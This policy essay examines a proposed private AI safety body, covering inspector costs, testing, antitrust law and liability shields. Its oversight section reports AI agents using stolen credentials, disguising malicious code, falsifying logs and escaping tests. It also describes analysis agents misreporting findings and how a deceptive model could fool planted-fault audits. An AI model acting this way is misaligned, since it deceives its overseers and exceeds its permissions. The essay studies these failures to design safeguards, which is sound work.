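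Permanent inspectors are expensive. If each one cost $1 million a year, 40 would cost $40 million. Thomas argues that a private body could pay market wages from industry fees, free of government salary limits. Like council members, the inspectors would need a paid cooling-off period before they could work for a developer. If $N$ inspectors earn $w$ a year, stay for $T$ years on average and get full pay for $c$ years after leaving, the cooling-off period costs

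$$\frac{Nwc}{T}$$

a year. For 40 inspectors who stay four years and then wait one year, that is $10 million. Some would leave for universities or other harmless jobs and need no such pay, so the true cost would be lower. A year seems long enough for most technical secrets to lose much of their value, given how quickly developers replace their models.

Inspectors with access to every developer's secrets will attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems earlier in the year. In one, someone stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A body with records from several developers would be a more tempting target than METR, so its staff should leave confidential files on each developer's systems and take away only what the council needs.

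### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some information under a March 2025 agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards); threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skills that could help somebody build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

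This is useful for defence, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. It would help much less in deciding on the leading firm's next release. The three categories don't expressly include release plans, the computing power used for a training run, full safety test results or the developer's reasons for thinking a model safe. An incident in which a model misbehaved but caused no harm might count as a capability of concern, but the firm could equally treat it as a training problem and keep it private. The Forum's description also doesn't mention a deadline for sharing information or a penalty for failing to share it.

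Developers should give the missing information to the inspectors rather than to other members, even where competition law would allow members to share it, because it is what a rival would most like to know. They should have to report defined events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, so that a firm doesn't have to decide whether an event is worrying before reporting it.

### Testing by SAFA or by the government

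SAFA's working group had not decided whether to run tests itself or leave them to CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The case for CAISI is strongest where tests involve national security. CAISI can test in classified settings, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that national security testing needs expertise found only in government institutes and their partner agencies. A private tester would also be unwise to collect detailed knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons just to find out whether a model has it.

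The working group's doubts about CAISI's resources have some basis. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI, the British counterpart, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In their published accounts of several 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. These accounts may understate CAISI's work, some of which is secret.

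CAISI's other weakness is its dependence on the administration, which more money would not fix. According to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June 2026. Neither the companies nor the rest of the government has a legal duty to act on those assessments. AISI now mentions working with a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which may be CAISI's new name.

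SAFA should therefore do some testing of its own. CAISI could keep the tests that need classified knowledge. SAFA's inspectors could examine how models behave during training and internal use, and repeat a sample of CAISI's unclassified tests. SAFA could publish its findings if the White House silenced CAISI, and CAISI would go on testing if the leading firm weakened SAFA. Each would have to obtain the model and its records separately, because two testers relying on one package prepared by the developer would share blind spots.

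### When only the leader's models can do the checking

METR's team had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (pieces of text) long. The team could not read them all, so it delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other agents running the same model had taken part in the misconduct under investigation.

Wijk and colleagues report that one analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The agent that summarised this transcript did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive, and a second agent suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem. The investigators did not catch Sol lying to them,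 but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Rost argues that oversight requires an overseer who can evaluate the system independently, and that disclosure stops helping without one. His evidence is six cases that he rated himself, and he acknowledges that weak institutions could explain the pattern as well as capable AI could. Both explanations partly fit METR's experience, since more time and staff would have reduced its dependence on Sol but probably would not have removed it.

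Planted faults can be used to test auditors and also to estimate how many faults an analysis model misses. Suppose the model finds 16 of the 20 faults planted in the transcripts, and also finds 40 real faults. If the real faults are equally hard to find, it has caught about 80 per cent of them, so there are about 50 in all and it has missed about ten. A deceptive model could spoil this estimate by reporting the planted faults and hiding the real ones, so the planted faults have to look authentic.

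People can also read a random sample of the transcripts. If they read 100 carefully and find no concealed misconduct, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all the transcripts contain any. In a set of 1,300, almost 40 could still contain it, so sampling is better at detecting a common problem than a rare and serious one.

A weaker model from another source can also help, because checking a claim is easier than discovering it. The body could run an open model inside the developer's secure systems to check whether each passage the stronger model cites exists and supports the conclusion. The developer would not control the open model, and no confidential transcript would have to leave those systems.

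All these checks depend on truthful records. The team found small, experimental falsifications in more than 7 per cent of its transcripts, and could not rule out that agents had altered some logs without leaving a trace. While a model runs, developers should copy its logs to a machine it can't reach. Inspectors can compare these copies with outside records, such as a cloud provider's usage data or the logs of a company that an agent has attacked. If the records disagree, or the analysis model misses too many planted faults, the council should treat the test as unfinished and keep the release on hold.

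## Competition law and agreements between rival developers

When a safety council holds back a model, it acts under an agreement that includes the developer's competitors. Agreements between rivals to delay or withhold products are likely to raise serious problems under American competition (antitrust) law. A shared safety body needs to know which of its activities are lawful, partly because legal doubt gives firms an excuse not to cooperate. If the leading firm claims that its lawyers forbid it to share a test result, the other members will find that hard to dispute.

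### How the law treats agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts use two standards to decide which are illegal. They condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, without considering the reasons for them (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Agreements to fix prices or limit output are the standard examples. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

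Courts are also more lenient with a restriction that makes a useful joint project work (an ancillary restraint) than with one that stands alone (a naked restraint). Two developers who write a test together can agree to keep the questions secret, because the test would be useless otherwise. An agreement to release nothing before June would be a naked restraint, because it would not help them write the test.

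A safety body would probably lose an antitrust case if it argued that competition itself is too dangerous for AI, even if its founders believe that. In 1978 an association of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A safety body can still argue that a common test helps customers choose a safer model, because that benefits competition.

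Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides on its own to slow down does not violate it. Customers and competitors can sue over an illegal agreement, and courts triple the damages they win. Each defendant is liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others contribute, so a small member of a body that includes Google could have to pay all the damages itself.

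### Joint safety work, from the safest to the riskiest

Warning competitors about a vulnerability carries the least antitrust risk. If Google tells OpenAI about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, each can still price and release its products as it likes. The danger is that the warning might also reveal a launch date.

Shared tests are usually lawful too, because they let buyers compare products. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. Independent inspectors would reduce this problem.

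Certification carries more risk because a developer without a certificate may lose customers. The body should publish its criteria and connect each one to a specific danger. It should also test non-members' models at cost, because a certificate available only to members would give the founders control over a competitor's sales.

An agreement among members not to deal with uncertified firms is much riskier. Suppose several cloud companies agreed to rent computing power only to developers with a SAFA certificate. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas association had denied its burner a seal of approval under the influence of competitors, and that utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an antitrust violation. In 1985 the Court limited automatic condemnation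 mostly to boycotts by firms that have market power or control something rivals need. Large cloud companies could well meet that description. A cloud company that decided independently to require certificates would face much less antitrust risk.

Agreements on release dates or limits on the pace of development carry the most legal risk because they resemble an ordinary restriction on output. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each firm decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. An intermediate version, in which each firm signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one firm's failed test would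 still stop another firm's work.

The commitments, notifications and penalties that make a pause credible are also evidence of an agreement between the firms. A safety council can reduce the legal risk by judging each model on its own results. If firm A's model fails, the council could warn firm B and test B's model quickly, but B should have to stop only if its own model fails.

### The Hydrolevel case

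The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had more than 90,000 members and published over 400 codes and standards when its best-known antitrust case reached the Supreme Court. Forty-six states had adopted its boiler code. Part of the code covered low-water fuel cutoffs, which help prevent explosions by stopping the fuel supply when the water in a boiler falls too low.

The manufacturer McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. In early 1971, Hydrolevel, a small competitor that sold a cutoff with a time delay, won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other company officials met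 the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a response.

James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it under his own name. An ASME employee followed the usual routine and forwarded the letter to Hardin, who chaired the subcommittee and so answered a question he had helped to write. By calling his answer an "unofficial communication", he avoided showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. The employee signed it without checking its accuracy and sent it on ASME stationery on 29 April 1971.

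The reply warned that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The warning was unfair and also poor engineering, because a cutoff placed high enough on the boiler could have a time delay and still shut the boiler off in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen began telling customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the first letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By the time the subcommittee considered the complaint, James was its chairman. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* described Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, another ASME committee investigated. It did not discover that James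 had helped write the original question, and it concluded that everyone had acted properly.

James's role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, and before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value. The other defendants settled, so the only one left was ASME, a non-profit that had gained nothing from the scheme.

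In May 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. The majority held that an organisation is liable when people who appear to speak for it use that apparent authority to violate antitrust law, even if they act only to benefit their employers. ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved their conduct. The Court replied that this rule would encourage ASME to know as little as possible about its committees. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million, more than a third of its annual budget as stated in the opinion.

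Justice Lewis Powell objected in his dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to crippling damages. This is a fair concern for a body that depends on volunteers. But ASME had let one person with a stake in the answer reply in its name without a check, and only ASME could change that procedure. The majority also left room for honest mistakes by noting that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations.

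### What committees should do differently

A modern version would need very few people. Suppose a safety code requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, and an engineer from the leading firm chairs the panel that interprets the code. A colleague writes to ask whether a model that anyone can download meets the requirement. The engineer replies that it does not, and by the end of the week the firm's sales staff are showing the reply to banks that use a competitor's open model.

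Committee members with commercial interests can still do useful work. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) describes their participation as ethical when the committee is balanced and members disclose their interests and act in good faith. However, disclosure to ASME would have helped less than it seems, because everyone already knew where James worked but did not know that he had helped write the question. The body should therefore require anyone who submits a question to name everyone who helped draft it.

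Members' employees could explain the technical issues, but the body's own staff should write the answer. A second staff member should check the reasoning, and the person who signs the answer should be able to defend it. If an answer could affect an identifiable product, its developer should see a draft and have a few days to respond. The body should publish every answer so that competitors do not first hear of it from a customer they have lost.

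Labelling an answer "unofficial" is no protection, since McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used one despite that label. With thousands of questions a year, staff could answer simple ones by quoting the code and refer any that require judgement to a panel. Complaints should go to people who had no part in the original answer. When the body corrects a mistake, it should send the correction to everyone who received the first answer and require members to stop using it in sales.

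These rules also protect the leading firm. Its rivals could use the same tactic to mark the leader's model as unsafe, and they would have more people to sit on committees.

### What the existing protections give

Congress and the antitrust agencies have reduced the legal risk of some joint work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) dates from 1984, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004.

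| Protection | What it gives | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| NCRPA, for joint research and production | The rule of reason; single damages if the venture notifies the government; legal fees in some cases | Agreements that restrict output |
| The 2004 extension, for standards bodies | The same protections for the body itself | Member firms that take part and stand to benefit |
| Antitrust policy statement of 2014 | The agencies' view that sharing technical cyber threat information properly is unlikely to be a problem | Private and state lawsuits; release dates and pace |
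| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for sharing cyber threat indicators and defences | Most AI risks unrelated to cybersecurity |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current enforcement intentions on one proposed plan | Private and state lawsuits; a later change of mind |

The NCRPA fits much of SAFA's likely work, since its definition of a joint venture includes testing and the exchange of research information, according to Felstead. To get the limit on damages, a venture must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of its written agreement, and the limit covers only what the notice describes. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the American law firm Holland & Knight says the Act only partly protects agreements on pace. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce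 a risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a right of review.

The 2004 extension protects only organisations that write voluntary consensus standards through an open process, with balanced interests and a right of appeal. SAFA would have trouble qualifying if its three founders held all the votes. Even if a body qualified, its protection would not cover a leading firm that misused a committee. The firm could still owe triple damages for conduct where the body owed only single damages, which is a sensible way to divide the risk.

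The 2014 statement, from the Justice Department and the FTC, covers exchanges of technical details such as threat signatures, but not exchanges about prices, output or business plans. The 2015 Act is stronger because it is a statute, but Congress gave it an expiry date and has since renewed it for short periods, so a body should check that it is in force before relying on it.

A business review letter from the US Department of Justice might be the most useful protection for SAFA. The applicant describes a plan in full, and the department states whether it currently intends to sue. A review takes too long to use for a single model release, but SAFA could submit its standing rules on testing, certification and confidentiality before it opens. The department normally publishes the request with its answer, so the founders would also have to show outsiders their rules.

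Felstead also wants the agencies to replace their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update, but they do not appear to have issued one by early December.

The Justice Department published a nine-page memo on AI on 3 December. It explains how prosecutors will judge a company's efforts to obey existing law and states that it "creates no new legal obligations" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo* (Eslinger, 2026) also describes it as guidance on corporate compliance programmes. Neither account mentions agreements between competitors, so the memo is probably of little use to SAFA.

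### The waiver dispute of autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between AI developers, or at least enable them to talk by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies do not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and compared this work to cooperation between airlines.

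Altman and Amodei disagreed less than it seemed. As Altman said, companies can begin useful safety work without an exemption from competition law, but they still need one before they sign an agreement to slow down.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, distrusted the request. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the leading developers wanted protection from newer competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to discussion, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. He was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI and offered to meet any frontier developer, but said none had asked.

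Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety cooperation does not need an exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. According to the legal analysis on Mondaq that collects these responses, a coordinated slowdown raises harder questions than sharing information about threats. Kanter's answer is persuasive for cooperation on vulnerabilities and tests, but it does not make an agreement on the pace of development lawful.

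By October the request had apparently grown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which would go well beyond Amodei's waiver for conversations. Senator Josh Hawley had already said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

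Most antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance or business review letters. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller similarly thinks that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

### The class action against four developers

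On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed, largely through public statements on the day of the essay, to slow development, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

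The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove an agreement. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the same day, but they did not necessarily promise to act on them. Courts generally require more than similar behaviour by competitors, and each company had its own reasons for caution after the Hugging Face incident. The private talks that Lehane described might provide better evidence, if they covered pace. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers received worse models than they would have otherwise.

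Even a modest loss per customer could make the case expensive. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 per cent less for six months, each subscriber would lose $6. For 10 million subscribers, the loss would be $60 million, or $180 million after the court triples it.

SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case from that of the other defendants and move it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused the separation. That ruling did not decide whether the companies had broken the law, and no decision on the merits appears to have followed by early December. The lawsuit still gives SAFA's founders a reason to be careful, because a written rule on pace would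 itself be the kind of agreement that the plaintiffs now have to prove.

### Whether Congress should grant an exemption

The best argument for an exemption is that a joint pause may be necessary, yet existing law protects it least. A developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Guidance cannot remove the legal risk of a joint pause, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A company's lawyers may reasonably advise against a pause even if they expect to win a lawsuit over it, since winning could take years.

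The best argument against an exemption is that most safety work does not need one, while companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion. One of the Chamber's contributors points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and *Hydrolevel* is a good example. Congress could instead require every developer above a stated threshold to stop when a model fails a test. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, as Felstead notes, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The law would also bind developers that had refused to join the body.

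A firm that is a year ahead can pause for six months by itself and still be in front, so it has less need for an agreement with its rivals. In a close race, a developer that pauses alone for even six weeks might lose first place. An exemption from competition law is therefore most useful when no firm is far ahead.

A shared limit on the rate of capability growth can also protect the leader. If every firm agreed to slow from 12 points a year to 6 on the hypothetical index, a 3-point lead would grow from three months to six. A fixed ceiling on capability helps rivals instead, because they can catch up while the leader waits at the ceiling. Firms will tend to support whichever limit favors them, and can give sincere safety reasons for either.

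Expensive tests can favour the leader as well. Suppose a rule costs every developer $100 million a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for A, with $10 billion in sales, and 10 per cent for E, with $1 billion. If E leaves the market and half its customers move to A, A gains $500 million in sales. In general, if the rule costs the leader $F$ and brings it extra sales of $D$ at a profit margin of $m$, the leader comes out ahead when

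$$mD > F.$$

At a margin of 40 per cent, A makes an extra $200 million and pays $100 million for the rule, so its willingness to pay for an expensive rule is poor evidence that the rule is about safety. The body could charge smaller developers less for the same test, as long as it did not make the test easier.

A's dominance also strengthens one argument for legal protection. If B, C, D and E adopt a test that A's model fails, A can sue them, and it can afford a longer lawsuit than they can. The threat alone may persuade them to drop the test. But an exemption for the four firms would let them hold back a safe model simply because it was better than theirs.

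Congress should therefore not exempt agreements between the members from competition law. If it grants any protection, it should protect decisions that a council without member delegates makes after hearing the affected developer and publishes with written safety reasons. A public agency should be able to inspect the evidence and overturn the decision, as the SEC can with FINRA's penalties. The protection should exclude talks about prices or customers and expire after a few years unless Congress renews it. It also needs to cover state law, because otherwise the council's decisions could still be challenged under state law. California, for example, will have a new law against unlawful monopolisation in 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

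## Liability shields for members, the body and its officers

An antitrust exemption does not protect anyone from other lawsuits. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to sponsor an agreement among AI developers that is exempt from antitrust liability. Under such an agreement, a hospital that lost its records to an AI agent could still sue the agent's developer, and the developer could still sue the safety body for calling its model dangerous. A liability shield removes or reduces what the defendant has to pay in such cases.

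A shared safety body might involve four different shields, and a legislature could grant any of them without the others.

| What the shield protects | Who gains | Who loses | How behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers whose certified models cause harm | Developers, especially the largest | People the models injure | Developers seek certificates but have less reason to take other precautions |
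| The body, when it makes or applies rules | The body, and the public when a halt is justified | Developers it wrongly halts, and people harmed by weak standards | The body criticises powerful members more readily, but carelessness costs it less |
| Council members and staff | The individuals, and the body that wants to recruit them | Anyone they wrong | They decide without fear of personal ruin |
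| Safety reports that a court could use as evidence | Developers that report candidly | Injured people who need the evidence | Developers write more down, but may hide ordinary records among the reports |

### Immunity for the body

Without protection from lawsuits, a safety body has a financial reason to avoid criticising its leading member. Suppose its testers find a fault in firm A's next model, and publishing the finding would cost A $500 million in sales. If A has a 5 per cent chance of winning that sum in court, the body faces an expected loss of $25 million, plus legal fees even if it wins. Staying silent usually costs less, because people injured by the model would be more likely to sue A than the body. If the same finding concerned a small developer with $10 million at stake, the expected loss would be only $500,000. The body would therefore be more willing to criticise small firms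 than A, even if nobody on its staff favoured A.

American courts have held for decades that self-regulatory organisations in the securities industry, such as FINRA, are immune from damages for their regulatory work. The judges reasoned that these bodies do work the SEC would otherwise do, and that nobody could sue the SEC for damages over it. In *Sparta Surgical v. NASD* (1998), a company sued the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, for suspending trading in its shares during a public offering. A federal appeals court rejected the claim and thought the NASD would have been immune even if it had acted capriciously.

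The immunity covers only regulatory work. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), an investor sued after losing money on shares in WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. He blamed advertisements that promoted the Nasdaq market and its listed companies. Another appeals court let his case proceed because advertising a market is ordinary business. If a safety body sold consulting or advertised its members' models, it should likewise be liable for what it said.

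Immunity also protects a regulator that does too little. Investors generally can't recover damages from FINRA for failing to police a broker, so the SEC has to press FINRA to do its job. SAFA, as planned, would have no such agency overseeing it, which removes both the courts' reason for granting immunity and the main safeguard against abuse of that immunity.

Courts can also hold a body liable for a weak standard. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for its member blood banks. A patient had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, when the association had not told its members to use an available screening test. The jury found the association 30 per cent responsible. If SAFA had complete immunity, founders who wanted an easy test would not face this pressure.

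A narrower law could bar damages claims over safety decisions that the body makes in good faith after hearing the developer. The developer would still have a fast appeal to reverse the decision. The protection shouldn't cover decisions in which member firms voted on a competitor's model. Until then, SAFA could require member firms to waive damages claims over SAFA's findings, except for fraud. Because the waiver would be a contract, it would bind the leading firm but not its shareholders or developers outside the body.

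### Protection for council members and staff

A firm that expects to lose against the body can sue the people who work there instead. Even a weak case may frighten them, since a council member who earns $400,000 a year could not pay for a $3 million defence. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 limits the liability of volunteers at many non-profits, but it would not help the full-time, paid members that a safety council needs.

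Non-profits usually promise to pay their directors' legal costs and buy insurance to cover those costs. A safety body should make this promise in its bylaws, because otherwise the member firms could decide after a halt whether to defend the council members who voted for it. It should also keep the money in a separate fund, because a promise to pay from the general budget would be worthless if a lawsuit bankrupted the body.

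This protection should not cover bribery, statements the speaker knows to be false, or the theft of secrets. A staff member who passed A's training methods to B should remain personally liable, which also makes it safer for A to admit inspectors. The protection should always cover honest mistakes in reading test results, so that inspectors don't risk their savings.

### Confidential safety reports

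If a developer writes an honest account of an accident, that account may be the best evidence for an injured person who sues. The developer's lawyers may therefore advise engineers to discuss the accident by phone and write nothing down, which would keep other developers from learning from it.

Hospitals have the same problem, and Congress addressed it in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can analyse a medical error and send the analysis to a patient safety organisation, a government-listed outside group that compares reports from many hospitals. An injured patient generally cannot obtain the analysis or use it in court, with narrow exceptions that include some criminal cases in which a judge has first reviewed the material privately. The hospital also may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

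The Act doesn't protect a patient's medical record, billing records or anything else the hospital keeps separately from its safety reports. Otherwise a hospital could hide damaging documents by sending copies to a patient safety organisation. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that a patient's family could have incident reports that state law required the hospital to keep, even though the hospital had put them in its protected system.

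An AI version could protect a developer's explanation of why an agent escaped from a test, along with its engineers' ideas for preventing another escape. The agent's logs, the test results and any incident report the rules require should remain available to courts. Otherwise, a leading firm with a large legal department would be best able to move awkward records into the protected category.

Under the Act, a patient safety organisation generally cannot publish information that identifies a hospital without the hospital's consent. If an AI safety body copied the whole Act, the leading firm could veto any report that named the firm. A body that oversees its members must be able to act on protected reports and publish its conclusions, even if nobody can use the original reports in a lawsuit.

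Hospitals also have less to fear from candour than AI developers do, because a patient safety organisation cannot punish them. A safety council might halt a release because of what a developer reported. Protection from lawsuits would not remove that reason to stay silent, so developers should have to report defined events whether or not the law protects their analysis.

### How a shield changes spending on safety

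Shields for developers need the most care because they can make precautions unprofitable. Suppose a firm can spend $30 million to cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Without a shield, its expected damages fall from $100 million to $50 million, so it buys the precautions.

If a shield covers half the damages, the firm would pay only $2.5 billion after an accident. The same precautions would then save it $25 million, less than they cost, so it wouldn't buy them. The accident would be twice as likely, and the injured people or the public would bear the other half of the loss.

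More generally, suppose precautions cost $c$ and reduce the probability of an accident by $\Delta p$. If the accident would cause damage $D$ and a shield covers a share $\sigma$ of it, the firm buys the precautions only when

$$(1-\sigma)\,\Delta p\,D > c.$$

In the example, any shield that covers more than 40 per cent of the damages stops the purchase. Even a small shield would discourage precautions that cost nearly as much as they save.

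Certification can restore the firm's incentive to take precautions if the firm keeps the shield only when it takes them. The table shows the cost of the precautions plus the damages the firm expects to pay.

| Rule | Cost to the firm with precautions | Cost without precautions |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | $80 million | $100 million |
| Half the damages covered, whatever the firm does | $55 million | $50 million |
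| Half the damages covered, only with verified precautions | $55 million | $100 million |

Under the last rule, the firm buys the precautions and is $25 million better off than it would be without a shield. The public gets the safer model, but injured people still bear half the loss unless someone else compensates them.

The result depends on verification. Suppose the firm gets its certificate by lying about the precautions. If an accident happens, investigators discover the lie with probability $v$, and the firm must then pay all the damages. Its expected cost in millions of dollars is $50+50v$, compared with $55 million for an honest firm, so lying costs less if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. That threshold would rise to 30 per cent if the shield covered all the damages, so a more generous shield requires investigators who are more likely to discover a lie.

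Even perfect verification covers only the precautions that the certificate requires, and a developer may discover a new danger after its model passes. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill that would have protected certified developers, warns that those developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for emerging risks. The certificate should therefore require continued testing and prompt repairs.

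### Why the largest firm gains most

A company can't pay more than it has, so a shield is worth less to a poor company. If an accident has probability $p$ and causes damage $D$, a complete and unconditional shield saves a firm with assets $W$ about

$$p\,\min(D,W).$$

If there is a 2 per cent chance of an accident that causes $5 billion in damages, the shield is worth $100 million to a leading firm that could pay in full. A firm with $500 million would go bankrupt after paying that much, so the shield is worth only $10 million to it.

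If certification costs each firm $20 million, the leader will apply but a small firm won't. Banks and hospitals may then prefer the leader's model, especially if the shield also protects businesses that use it. The leader probably also has more users, so it has more chances of causing an accident. It may have helped write the standard its model must meet.

The small firm's lack of money also weakens the case for relying on lawsuits alone. The $30 million precautions would reduce its expected payments by only $5 million, so it would not buy them even without a liability shield. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that might have to pay $5 billion would charge less for a safer model.

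### Pooled insurance for nuclear accidents

Before the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million per nuclear accident, and power companies were unwilling to build reactors that might bankrupt them. The Act added $500 million in federal coverage and capped total liability at $560 million.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool that the industry pays for after an accident. Each plant now buys about $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the pool provides around $15 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that limit, although the Act commits Congress to consider further compensation.

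In return for the limit, the companies must give up many of their usual defences after a sufficiently serious accident, so victims don't have to prove that anybody was careless. A federal agency also licenses and inspects the reactors, as the incentive example requires. But the pool has never had to pay. Claims from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident stayed within the ordinary insurance, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would handle a larger disaster.

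A similar pool would cost each AI developer much more because there are so few of them. Three firms would have to promise $5 billion each to provide $15 billion. The pool would also weaken each firm's incentive to take precautions. If three members share a $5 billion loss equally, precautions that cost one firm $30 million would save it less than $17 million and its two rivals about $33 million together, so the firm would not take them voluntarily.

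The rivals would therefore have a financial reason to make the firm take the precautions, and a shared safety body could give them a way to do so. This is an advantage of a pool, since each member would pay for letting another's dangerous model through. But rivals would still profit from delaying a safe model, so they shouldn't decide whether it is released.

### Ball's proposal for competing certifiers

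*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more limited shield. Government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers, and each developer could choose whether to join. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would receive protection from tort liability (responsibility for civil wrongs such as negligence) when customers misused its models.

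For example, a fraud victim might sue the developer whose model the criminal used to write convincing messages. The shield would protect the developer if it were certified. The shield would not obviously cover OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, because no customer had misused them. In a less clear case, a customer might give an agent a vague instruction that the agent carried out illegally, and a court would have to decide whether the customer had misused the agent or the model was at fault.

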